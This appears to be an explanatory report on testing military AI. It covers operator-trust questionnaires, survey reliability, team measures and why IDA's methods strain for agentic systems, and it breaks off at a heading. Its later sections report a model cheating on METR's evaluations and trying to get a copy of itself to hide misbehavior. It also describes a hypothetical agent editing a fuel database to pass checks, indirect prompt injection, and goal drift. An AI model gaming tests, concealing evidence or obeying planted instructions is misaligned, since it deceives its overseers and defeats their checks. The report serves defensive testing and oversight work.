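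In this invented example, a robot reports mines to three squads. A squad can dig at once, which takes 50 minutes, or first check the report with a hand-held detector, which takes five minutes and is always right. In dry sand, 95% of the robot's reports are correct, so a squad that digs without checking wastes an average of 2.5 minutes per report. That is less than the five minutes a check takes, so the squad should dig at once. In wet clay, only 60% of the reports are correct. Digging without checking wastes an average of 20 minutes per report, so the squad should check first.

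| Squad | Trust score in sand | Trust score in clay | Reports accepted unchecked in sand | Reports accepted unchecked in clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 5.8 | 94% | 91% |
| B | 5.9 | 3.6 | 93% | 12% |
| C | 5.8 | 3.5 | 92% | 89% |

In sand, the three squads look the same. In clay, Squad A still trusts the robot and loses about 19 minutes per report. Squad B trusts it less, checks most reports and loses about seven minutes per report. Squad C also trusts it less but accepts nearly every report without checking, and loses about 18 minutes. Perhaps Squad C's only hand-held detector is broken, or its soldiers are too busy to check.

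Testers with only the trust scores would think Squads B and C were equally well calibrated. With only the reliance figures, they would see no difference between Squads A and C and might send both for the same training. That could help Squad A, but Squad C, which already knows that the robot does badly in clay, needs a working detector instead.

The right amount of reliance also depends on how much harm an error could do. If the squads were deciding whether to drive over ground the robot had declared clear, an error could kill someone, and they might sensibly check everything, even in sand. So no single TOAST score is correct for a robot that is right 60% of the time. Testers could make the comparison easier by also asking soldiers how many of the robot's next 100 reports they expect to be correct. They could then compare a guess of 90, for example, directly with the true figure of 60.

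Testers should also record which reports the soldiers accept without checking. If Squad B chose the 12% it left unchecked at random, about four in ten of those reports would be false. If it accepted only reports from the drier patches, far fewer might be false. Only the second pattern would show that the squad knew when the robot was reliable.

Any of these measurements can go out of date. If retraining makes the robot reliable in clay, Squad B will keep wasting time on checks until it learns of the improvement. An update that made the robot worse in sand would be more dangerous, because all three squads have learned to trust it there.

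### Common mistakes about trust

Razin and colleagues count more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology and offer their own. By their definition, a person who trusts a machine gives it power over some of their goals, believing that they couldn't achieve those goals better alone. This definition is broader than what TOAST measures, and it makes vulnerability part of trust, since the machine may fail.

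Razin and colleagues call it a myth that operators automatically trust a system more if it is more transparent. An accurate account of a bad system should reduce trust. Explanations can also add to an operator's workload or cause confusion, which may lead people to distrust a good system. Razin and colleagues cite research in which people decided whether to trust an AI based on a rough overall impression of it, rather than by examining each explanation as designers often assume they will. Sometimes the appearance of transparency was enough to gain their trust. For example, a robot that displayed "metal detected, high confidence" beside every report might gain trust that its reports didn't deserve.

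Tate similarly thinks an explanation is useful only if it improves how operators rely on the machine or supports a claim in an assurance case. Testers can test the effect on reliance by showing the robot's explanations to some squads and not others. If the explanations help, soldiers should accept more correct reports and fewer false ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only made them less careful.

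Razin and colleagues also reject the idea that developers should maximize trust. They say that vendors have an interest in doing so, while testers should check whether trust matches performance. Their car industry example is weaker than the Patriot one. They attribute more than 700 crashes involving Tesla's driving software to likely overtrust and note that Teslas account for 91% of self-driving crashes. Showing that overtrust was the cause would require knowing how far people drove with each system and what the drivers were doing before they crashed.

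Workload complicates measurement further, because overloaded operators, like those in Squad C, may rely on a machine they don't trust when they have no time to do anything else. Some experiments suggest that people under stress will follow a robot into danger even when they don't believe it is competent. Razin and colleagues therefore recommend combining questionnaires, which measure only the attitudes an operator is aware of, with records of behavior and, where possible, physiological measurements.

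They also warn that a failure in one function can reduce trust in others, even unrelated ones. A squad whose robot got stuck in a ditch might stop believing its mine reports. The order of events in a trial can therefore affect trust scores. If every squad reaches the ditch on the first day, testers can't separate its effect on trust from that of the robot's detection rate.

### An older scale and a shorter one

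More than 60 trust questionnaires exist for people who work with automation, robots and computers, according to Razin and colleagues. The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Some of its 12 items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive," so someone who agrees with every item will not get a high score. But that item may confuse soldiers who are rating a device such as a mine detector.

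In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers in Australia tested the scale in two studies with 270 Americans each. Participants read a short description of an AI product, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. One study varied how well the product performed, and average trust differed between the good and bad versions by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. The other varied the product's integrity, such as whether it acted in the user's interest, and average trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

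The answers formed two groups, which may correspond to trust and distrust. The researchers acknowledge that the wording could also have caused this grouping, since people may respond differently to reverse-scored items.

Twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a task, so the researchers also made a three-item version. It asks people whether they are confident in the AI assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, the short version did about as well as the long one. Answers to its three questions were extremely consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. This makes the short version dependable, but it also means that the questions ask nearly the same thing.

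| | TOAST | Trust in Automation Scale | Three-item form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Separate parts | Understanding and performance | Possibly trust and distrust | None |
| People in the validation studies | Military-affiliated and civilian samples | Americans recruited online | Americans recruited online |
| Link to behavior | Almost none in the 2022 experiment | Intentions only in the 2025 studies | Intentions only |
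| Likely use in a trial | Between missions, to find out why trust changed | Before and after a trial | During a mission, to follow changes |

In the first two Australian studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the products. Participants had only read about the products and said what they would do, which may be why this result looks far better than TOAST's. Someone who has just agreed that an assistant is reliable will probably also agree that they would follow its advice. Porter and Fealing set a harder test by using real choices, and these studies don't show whether the older scale would have passed it. The Australian researchers call for tests against actual behavior.

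A validated scale can also lose its validity if people change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines how researchers use and alter what it calls the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale", and warns that validity is easily lost this way. For example, a tester might remove the question about deception because soldiers laugh at it, or reduce seven possible answers to five to fit the form. The published evidence applies to the original scale, even if each change may seem harmless. The Australian researchers also replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant" in their short form, but they then tested the new wording.

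Questionnaires described as "validated" can be supported by very different amounts of evidence. Those that Razin and colleagues recommend include the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which is about robots. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), a page from George Mason University, uses a checklist to assess how the developer validated the scale. According to the checklist, the developer reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability, and didn't test the scale's factor structure. Testers who pick a recommended questionnaire should therefore still look at the original study.

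### Validated and custom surveys

These problems also arise when testers survey soldiers about workload, training and how easy a system is to use. Some validated questionnaires are available. A DOT&E briefing, *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), names the NASA TLX for workload and the System Usability Scale. IDA and the Army's test organization have developed another, which asks whether training covered what soldiers need in real operations and whether they feel able to use the system afterward.

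Adam Miller of IDA writes in a 2024 abstract in the Test Science Research Document Library that testers still widely use unvalidated custom surveys, which makes it hard to decide how many people to survey and how to interpret their answers. He used data from recent tests to compare the statistical properties of these surveys with those of validated ones.

A survey's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. When reliability is low, testers need more people to detect the same difference. In an invented example, two groups of soldiers use different versions of a robot, and their real levels of trust differ by half a standard deviation. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, testers need about 70 soldiers in each group if the survey's reliability is 0.9, and about 126 if it is 0.5. Most operational tests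 involve far fewer operators than that, so testers who find no difference with a custom survey may have missed a real one.

A validated questionnaire may not cover what testers need to know. If they want to find out whether soldiers can read the robot's display in bright sunlight, they will probably have to write their own question. DOT&E's *Survey Pre Testing and Administration in OTE* (2017) told testers to pretest such surveys before submitting the test plan, to check that the answers will be useful for the analysis. This pretest is separate from the rehearsal just before a trial, when it is too late to fix a question that soldiers misunderstand, for example by taking "the system" to mean the radio.

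Guidance from IDA advises against reading surveys aloud, because the rank, tone and body language of the person asking can influence the answers, especially from people of lower rank. For example, a private who thinks a robot is useless may still tell a colonel that it is excellent.

*Surveys in Operational Test and Evaluation* (Grier and Freeman, 2015), an IDA briefing on DOT&E's earlier guidance, covers which measures of people's work with a system surveys can and can't provide. Testers can ask soldiers how tiring a task felt, but they should time the task rather than ask how long it took.

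### Measuring the team

Even good measures of the robot and of each soldier may not explain how well they perform together. Suppose the robot finds 90% of the mines on a range by itself, and soldiers with hand-held detectors find 80%. If their misses are independent, together they should find 98%. In a trial, they find only 92%, because the soldiers find two of every ten mines the robot misses instead of the expected eight.

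One possible reason is that the soldiers search less carefully where the robot has reported clear ground. Another is that the soldiers and the robot both have trouble with the same plastic mines. To find out which, testers could have some soldiers search the same ground without seeing the robot's reports. If these soldiers find eight of the ten, the problem is how soldiers use the reports. If they also find only two, the army needs a different kind of detector.

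In 2023, IDA's Leonard Wilkins, with Sparrow, Fealing, Wojton and others, proposed a framework of measures for such teams. It covers all the interactions among team members, as well as each member's performance and the interface between person and machine. For the robot and its squad, the measures might include how long a handover takes, how often a message goes unnoticed, and whether a soldier's correction changes what the robot does next. The framework's abstract in the document library doesn't mention a trial in a real test. Until someone tries the framework, nobody can say whether its measures predict mission success better than recording whether the team cleared the lane on time.

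Teams also need *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. In a 2023 IDA introduction to measuring it, Green, Armstrong and Mantua write that operators with more of it perform better and make fewer errors. Many systems under test are required to maintain or improve it, but the researchers say that operational testers have no standard measure, so their approach varies between programs. Shaffer and Armstrong add in a 2024 abstract that some tests don't measure it at all. They did a meta-analysis of SALIANT, a method for measuring it in teams using indicators that testers adapt to each task.

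Testers could pause an exercise and ask each soldier in the robot's squad which part of the lane the robot has cleared and where it will go next. They couldn't do this often because it would interrupt the mission. But unlike questions about trust, these questions have right answers, which testers can look up in the robot's records. If a soldier strongly agrees with every TOAST statement about understanding the system but then points to the wrong end of the lane, testers have found a misunderstanding that they would have missed with the questionnaire alone.

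## Where do these methods fall short for adaptive and agentic AI?

The mine-clearing robot has one job, a fixed set of sensors and a detector that changes only when engineers retrain it. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory and sometimes delegating to other agents. An agent in a headquarters might be told to keep a brigade supplied. It would choose which databases to read, assign route planning to a second agent, and retrieve from memory that a bridge was blocked last week. Militaries are already buying such systems for command and control, which means directing forces in a mission. The Pentagon announced one, Agent Network, in June 2026.

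Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how much confidence existing methods can justify in these agents. They take the structure of the assurance case from IDA's 2016 licensing framework and conclude that the weak part is the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Testers can still run trials and complete every required report, but they have less reason to think the agent in the field will behave like the one they tested.

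### The August 2026 study

The researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO military organizations, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice could be a measure, protocol or required procedure, provided the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what standard. The researchers asked what each method assumes about the system under test, kept eight of these assumptions and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work on operational testing, defense acquisition, AI evaluation or military AI policy.

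The method is qualitative, so the figure of 240 shows how widely the researchers looked, not how often anything failed. They ran no agents, but inferred the problems from descriptions of the methods and agents and illustrated them with imagined scenarios. They chose the interviewees through personal relationships. Public documents also leave out classified programs and much of what experienced testers do on a range but don't write down. When Richard and colleagues report no method for a problem, it means only that they found none in the public record.

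They sort the assumptions into four groups: whether testers can specify the system's behavior in advance (specifiability), whether that behavior stays the same (stability), whether tests of the parts indicate how the whole system will behave (composability), and whether a person can control the system (supervisability).

### Actions, inputs and tools that testers can't list

Testers can't try everything a system might do, so they divide its behavior into classes and test examples from each. This works only if they can describe and classify the behavior in advance. Suppose an agent recommends where to send units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and removing the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, test only the harmless one, and approve the class. An experienced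 tester would separate the two, but the agent can combine units, times, and places in ways nobody has classified yet.

An agent's final answer may not reveal a problem with how the agent reached it. An agent could produce a sound plan after opening a file it had no permission to read. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of steps, tool uses and decisions that led to the answer.

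Testers also assume that they can specify the system's inputs. In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and decides for itself which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult. If testers change the conditions, the agent may change its sources too, so both vary at once.

In a hypothetical test of such an agent, the map is right about 90% of ships in clear conditions, when the agent reads radar, and 70% under jamming, when it turns to day-old allied reports. If the testers randomized the jamming, design of experiments still gives a fair estimate of the jamming's total effect on this agent, a 20-point drop that includes the effect of the agent's choice of sources. But the testers can't tell how much of the drop came from the old reports. They could find out by fixing the sources in some runs, though an agent that can't choose its sources isn't quite the one the navy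 will use. The 20-point estimate will also no longer apply if an enemy later corrupts the allied reports.

The agent can also treat retrieved text as an instruction. An enemy could plant a sentence in a report telling the agent to ignore a certain ship, and the agent might obey it. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. Checking the report's format would not catch it.

The third assumption is that the set of connected tools and systems stays fixed. Suppose a new country joins a coalition and connects its agent to the others, bringing its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The certified list of connections is then out of date, even if nobody has changed the software that testers approved.

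Testers can partly address the large number of possible configurations by testing a small, well-chosen subset. Twenty tools that can each be on or off give about a million combinations, but eight configurations are enough to cover every on-off combination of every pair of tools. Those eight will reliably expose faults that depend on one or two tools, but may miss a fault that depends on three. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the assumption that only small combinations cause faults in agents.

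IDA's roadmap assumed that testers might not know which cues a system used, as with the car that detected rises in the ground instead of road edges. With an agent, testers may not even know what information it will receive.

### A frozen model in a changing system

Memory causes the most direct conflict with IDA's advice. Testers normally assume that their evidence stays current until someone declares a change. But in the scenario, the agent that maintains the map of ships also passes it from one watch to the next, without marking which entries are observations and which are its own inferences. The relieving officer might receive a map showing a submarine that no sensor detected. The model and software version haven't changed since the test, so no one is prompted to test again.

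Developers can fully follow the roadmap's advice on batch retraining and still defeat its purpose if the agent has memory. Even with every parameter frozen, the agent may answer the same question differently in March and in June because its memory has changed. For testing, it therefore belongs with systems that keep learning in the field. If testers run 59 trials without a failure, all with an empty memory, they have good evidence of how the agent performs when first fielded, but the results may not hold once it has stored memories.

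Wiping the memory at the end of each watch would make the system fixed again. Richard and colleagues object that freezing this memory would weaken the ability the navy wanted. A compromise, similar to IDA's batches, would let the agent record new memories but use only those that people had reviewed and tested. This would again cause delay, because the agent couldn't use the news of a blocked bridge until the next release.

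Another option in the study is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, including its starting memory, and regularly give it a sample of the fielded agent's real inputs. Testers have to measure the ordinary variation between runs before they can detect a change in behavior. Suppose the fielded agent and the copy disagree on 30 of 200 inputs, while two frozen copies disagree on 20 of a similar 200. The difference between 15% and 10% could easily be chance with samples of this size.

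Testers can also treat memory as a test factor by varying its contents while keeping everything else constant, with an agent without memory as a control. Researchers have used such a control to show that memory caused changes in agents' behavior. Treating memory this way is a promising extension of IDA's methods, though a memory that contains hundreds of notes has far more possible states than a factor like soil moisture.

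These methods also assume that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Agents vary from run to run, and each step's output feeds into the next, so an early difference can grow. In the study's scenario, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, although neither has made a mistake.

Errors can also compound across an agent's steps, as they do in a chain of modules. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. A real agent may notice a mistake and recover, or it may base later decisions on the mistake, so its actual success rate could be higher or lower.

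Repeated trials are still useful if testers run complete missions and reset the agent's memory and surroundings between them. Under those conditions, 59 missions without a failure support a 5% limit on the failure rate for missions of that kind, however many steps each one contains. But testers can't count the steps as separate trials. Twenty missions of 50 steps contain 1,000 decisions, but if the outcomes of decisions within a mission have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 93 independent decisions.

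Testers also can't extend the result to longer missions. Suppose the 59 clean missions had ten steps each, and the navy wants to use the agent for missions of 200 steps, which are 20 times as long. If the short missions really failed 5% of the time, the long ones would fail about 64% of the time, even if early errors didn't make later ones more likely.

Finally, testers assume that the goal stays the same during the test. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may change its priorities because new intelligence has arrived, as the commander wants, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new orders could be identical in both cases. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or in long tasks, and they found no accepted test for distinguishing such departures from sensible adaptation. IDA's normative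 oracle, the fixed standard for judging a machine's behavior over several years, has the same problem, because testers can't score a decision without knowing which goal it should serve.

### Emergent behavior among agents

Suppose a planning agent divides its work among three others, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a plan that would pass its own test, but the three plans are based on different positions and timetables for the same units. The fault appears only when the plans are combined, which violates the assumption of composability, that testers can reason about a whole system from its tested parts and their specified interactions. Staff officers used to coordinate such plans in person, which gave them a chance to notice the contradiction.

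A combination of models can also be less secure than each model alone. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a military team of agents would fail.

Porter and colleagues had foreseen much of this. They call behavior *emergent* when the interaction of parts produces effects that the parts don't have on their own. Emergent behavior can be expected or unexpected, and good or bad. Armies depend on good emergent behavior when infantry, artillery and aircraft achieve more together than separately. But a self-driving car that takes a shortcut through a cornfield because its designers never taught it which surfaces are roads is an ordinary design failure. The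 researchers warned that people compensate for the poor fit between military systems, and that this help disappears as machines begin to interact directly.

IDA researchers proposed gradually narrowing the set of cases to test. Testers would draw a network of the systems in a mission and label each connection with how likely it is, how much the mission depends on it and how easily it breaks. This network analysis would identify the groups of systems to test together. Testers would then run fast, simplified simulations across many conditions, followed by more detailed simulations of the suspicious cases and, finally, live trials.

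Some of the live evidence would come from a regular joint exercise. The Pentagon would include autonomous systems that were already in service or had reached a certain maturity. Testers would let the systems interact without planning individual trials, then check whether the simulations reproduced what had happened. The systems would have to record their own interactions, because human observers couldn't keep up. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact cause of odd behavior in such an exercise would be nearly impossible, so testers would have to investigate the behavior in controlled trials.

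They also favored making one joint organization mainly responsible for this testing, similar to the military's existing center for interoperability. It could maintain common simulations and bring together specialists, who are scarce and need clearances for many secret programs. Without it, the Army might test its system with an Air Force system while the Air Force ran the same test. The Pentagon would also need a rule for who repairs a fault that appears only when the two systems work together.

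A central body would reduce the number of tests, but not enough to make testing every group practical. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five. If every program tested all the groups of five it belonged to, each group would be tested five times, for a total of 77,520 tests. A central body would need only 15,504, but that is still far too many, even with just one set of conditions per group. Testing only pairs would be manageable, but the roadmap predicts that it won't be enough because effects can cascade from one pair of systems to the next.

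Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from the network analysis, which needs a list of the systems and their connections. Requiring such a list is reasonable for aircraft and minefield robots. But an agent that creates helpers or finds new tools during a mission adds to the network, so testers would have to limit what it may connect to or accept that their list is incomplete.

If the exercise takes place once a year and all 20 systems get monthly updates, the combination tested will be out of date within a month. An exercise with 300 encounters would also probably miss a harmful interaction that occurs once in a thousand encounters. Measurement is difficult in the laboratory too. According to Richard and colleagues, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

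Software agents are easier to test than robots in one respect, because testers can run the actual planning software thousands of times in a simulated headquarters without simulating physical conditions such as mud or radar echoes. Testers still need people in the simulation, since there is no accredited model of how officers make decisions.

The roadmap also makes a smaller proposal that scales better, which is to disable modules or corrupt their inputs and see how well the rest of the system copes. Richard and colleagues propose much the same for teams of agents, with deliberate faults at each handover drawn from a published list of 14 ways in which such teams fail. A chain of six agents has five handovers, so trying every fault at every handover takes 70 tests, or 700 with ten repetitions. Each extra agent in the chain adds only 14 tests before repetitions, but testers would still learn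 only about the kinds of fault already on the list.

In 2020, Porter and colleagues thought that the problems of emergence testing were probably more than five years away, a period that has now passed, but that the solutions would take a long time to develop. They also saw "no clear path forward" to thorough, cheap and fast regression testing for systems that rely on emergent behavior.

### An officer who approves everything

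The last of the eight assumptions is that a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it from doing harm. In the scenario, an agent continually recommends new tasks for units, and an officer approves them. Suppose it makes 40 recommendations an hour on a quiet day, which gives the officer 90 seconds for each. If a battle raises that to 240 an hour, the officer has 15 seconds. The approval rate may rise because the recommendations are good or because the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues say testers should record how often operators reject recommendations and why. Testers could also insert a few recommendations they know to be bad and count how many the officer approves.

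The study identifies supervisability as an assumption that agents weaken, but it doesn't assess methods for testing it. The researchers explain that these methods involve experiments on people, which their collection of practices didn't cover. This gap is serious because militaries commonly promise both rigorous testing and human oversight. IDA's work on trust partly fills it. Testers can compare how much operators rely on an agent with how well it performs under different conditions, as they would with the robot. But trust can be calibrated only against known performance, and an agent's performance may change as its memory grows.

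Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, note that testers of AI often rely on huge numbers of trials, but for most systems they can recruit tens of people at best. Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, and the researchers say testers don't currently check effectively whether this happens. They add that an algorithm with 95% reliability can do worse in practice than one with 90% if its users have trouble correcting it. For example, if users never overrule a correct answer, catching one in ten of the first algorithm's errors makes the team right 95.5% of the time, while catching seven in ten of the second's makes it right 97% of the time.

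### When the system games its test

All these methods also depend on the system attempting the task that testers set. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI models, found that a lot can go wrong when a system doesn't do so. In June 2026, it was measuring the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

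GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

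| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

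An invented example shows why the rule matters. An agent attempts 20 tasks, solves eight honestly, fails four and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 67% if they exclude the tasks where it cheated. More trials would make each figure more precise but would not remove the differences between them. The 40% figure measures how often the agent does the job by permitted means. It may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no way to cheat.

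A military agent could do something similar. Suppose testers score a planning agent on whether its plans pass an automated fuel check, and the agent can edit the database that the check reads. It might change the fuel figures so that its plans pass. Testers who saw only the results would then think it was the best planner in the competition.

The roadmap advises keeping the exact measures secret from developers, but this offers little protection here because the agent can look for them itself. Cognitive instrumentation, the built-in recording that IDA recommends, is more useful. With a record of every step, testers can find at least some of the cheating and score the results under each rule. If they kept only the final answers, they would probably count the cheating as success.

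Recording may also miss misbehavior that a model has learned to hide. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior. But if a future model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

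METR's tests used software tasks, not military ones, and METR thinks the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and the wording of the instructions. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Narrower claims, and what survives of IDA's approach

Richard and colleagues think that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in a headquarters", but that testers might be able to support narrower claims if the methods mature. They propose ten narrower claims, which cover every group of assumptions except supervisability.

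| Subject of the claim | What testers would try to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | An enemy can change the setting |
| Correct path | Testers can recognize unsafe steps behind a good answer | Reviewing every step is slow |
| Enforced limits | Software checks the most serious actions before they happen | Orders in ordinary language are too vague to serve as rules |
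| Detecting change | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | It takes many repeated runs |
| Explaining change | Testers can find the source and judge whether the change was justified | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Correcting memory | A correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | The error may have spread to other agents |
| The whole team | Confidence in the parts also holds for the team | Adding a member reopens the question |
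| Handovers | Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Agents write the messages during the mission |
| Tracing errors | Testers can find where a failure began and how it spread | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
| Emergent behavior | Testers can detect new abilities or goals | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claim about a limited mission resembles IDA's license, which is the part of IDA's work that holds up best for adaptive and agentic AI. An official could license the supply agent to suggest truck routes in one district, with a fixed list of databases and no power to issue orders. The evidence would also need an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it, as Richard and colleagues recommend, because permission based on evidence gathered while the agent's memory was empty shouldn't last all year.

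Safety software also remains useful, and may work better for an agent than for an aircraft. A separate program can check each of the agent's tool requests and block it if necessary. A rule against moving units assigned to the main attack without the commander's approval would have stopped the dangerous reassignment. Nobody would have needed to understand the agent's reasoning, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

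Recording becomes more important and more demanding. An agent's software would have to store the source of each memory when the memory is created, which Richard and colleagues say developers rarely do. Reviewing the records also takes a lot of work. Testers can use another language model as a judge, but in one experiment, changing only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The researchers would use such judges to find cases worth examining, not to certify a system.

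Graded autonomy also suits agents that advise officers, because their recommendations are already something like shadow decisions. But as with the fighter aircraft, the record doesn't show how an enemy would have responded to advice that nobody followed. Porter and colleagues offered, as a fallback, IDA's three-level scheme for rechecking systems that learn in the field, but it would have to be standard for agents with memory.

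The decision model works least well for agents, because to predict what an agent will do in an untested situation, testers would need to know how it will use memories it hasn't formed and documents nobody has written yet. The roadmap's preference for modular designs with readable outputs helps somewhat, since agents often pass one another messages in ordinary language, which any tester can read. But in the designs IDA had in mind, engineers specify what one module may pass to the next, whereas an agent can write anything, and the agent that receives the message may misunderstand it.

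### IDA's own work on language models

IDA has published more since 2024 on using language models than on testing agents that contain them. In *Large Language Model (LLM) Comparison Research*, Fisher (2024) analyzed data and looked at executive summaries, then compared the quality of this work and the time it took with GPT-4's. *An Introduction to Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (IDA, 2025) is a summary for potential users. In *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, Maiya (2025) shows how research centers can use language models to summarize, classify and extract information from documents, using open-source software designed for sensitive government settings. The case studies include defense legislation and descriptions of research grants.

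IDA says it is developing its testing methods to keep pace with research on language models. Besides benchmarks, it offers to analyze how models work internally and to attack them as an adversary would, but its web page lists these services without giving results.

The work closest to the problems of agents is a 2025 position paper by Freeman, Robert and Wojton, *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*. Wojton works in IDA's Operational Evaluation Division. They discuss how test methods must change for AI whose output varies from run to run, and how generative AI can help testers, for example by designing test cases. Richard and colleagues draw on the paper to argue that checking the format of retrieved text doesn't make it safe, and that testers need repeated trials and deliberate attacks to find out what caused a result.

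DOT&E and the Pentagon's research and engineering office also funded work on testing language models in 2025, but the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, not IDA, did that work. One of the researchers was Freeman, a former assistant director of IDA's Operational Evaluation Division.

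## How far has the Pentagon adopted this work?

The Pentagon's official advice on testing AI now includes several methods that IDA's researchers proposed. The Pentagon requires fewer of them, and no military program appears to have publicly reported using any of them on an AI system. The office that checks whether programs follow the rules on operational testing has also had far fewer staff since May 2025.

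### From a course to official guidebooks

The earliest sign of adoption is a 2019 acquisition course built on IDA's licensing framework. In August 2023, IDA supported a DOT&E workshop on testing AI. Two months later, Kristen Alexander, DOT&E's chief learning and AI officer, presented the office's own plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Courses and workshops spread ideas among officials but don't require anyone to use them.

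Written guidance has more force, though how much depends on the type of document. Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. DOT&E issued a manual on operational testing of AI in December 2024. The research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, followed with two guidebooks in 2025.

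The first of these, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, came out in February 2025. Like IDA's 2020 roadmap, it starts from the problem that testers can't easily generalize from a few tests of an AI system. It attributes this partly to models being hard to understand, sensitive to small changes in their inputs and often revised by developers. It recommends involving testers early and having them examine calibrated trust and emergent behavior, among other things.

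The February guidebook, however, has a narrower scope than the roadmap. It doesn't focus on systems whose only AI is a set of human-written rules, because it regards these as "just software". IDA's definition includes them. If the mine-clearing robot planned its route entirely by written rules, testers following the guidebook would have only ordinary software methods to use, but IDA's researchers would still want a decision model.

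The second guidebook is closer to IDA's work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in September and covers 13 challenges and 29 methods in about 200 pages. The methods include four that IDA's researchers had recommended (cognitive instrumentation, continuous testing, task-based certification and runtime assurance) as well as assurance cases. Each of the five gets three or four pages. The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so program managers don't have to use any of these methods.

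The table compares these five proposals with the September guidebook and the December 2024 manual. The last column lists other places the Pentagon could have found each idea.

| IDA's proposal | September 2025 guidebook | December 2024 manual | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive instrumentation | Recommended by name | Testers must collect data on how the system perceives, processes and acts | None obvious |
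| Continuous testing | Recommended by name | Testing must extend into operations, with a monitoring plan | Agile software development |
| Task-based certification | Recommended by name | Testers must evaluate the system's tasks, but there is no certificate for each task | The military's certification of its own people |
| Runtime assurance | Recommended by name | Testers must support monitoring, such as automatic alerts, shutdown or a return to an earlier version | Air Force research |
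| Assurance case | Recommended by name | Testers must collect evidence and develop a "rationale" for the system's performance | An earlier Pentagon strategy |

A shared idea is weak evidence that IDA's papers shaped the Pentagon's guidance. Porter and colleagues illustrated runtime assurance with an Air Force project, which the guidebook's writers could have known about anyway. Tate and colleagues based their 2016 licensing proposal partly on a Pentagon strategy that already called for assurance arguments, so the Pentagon influenced IDA first. The September guidebook says it draws on agile and iterative testing, which could explain why it covers continuous testing.

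Cognitive instrumentation is the idea most likely to have come from IDA, because the term is unusual. IDA also supports the office that issued both guidebooks, and its staff help draft guidance there, so some of their ideas probably reached the text, though we can't tell from a matching term who added it. Richard and colleagues more clearly drew on IDA's 2016 framework, but theirs is a research study that nobody is required to follow.

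### What the manual requires

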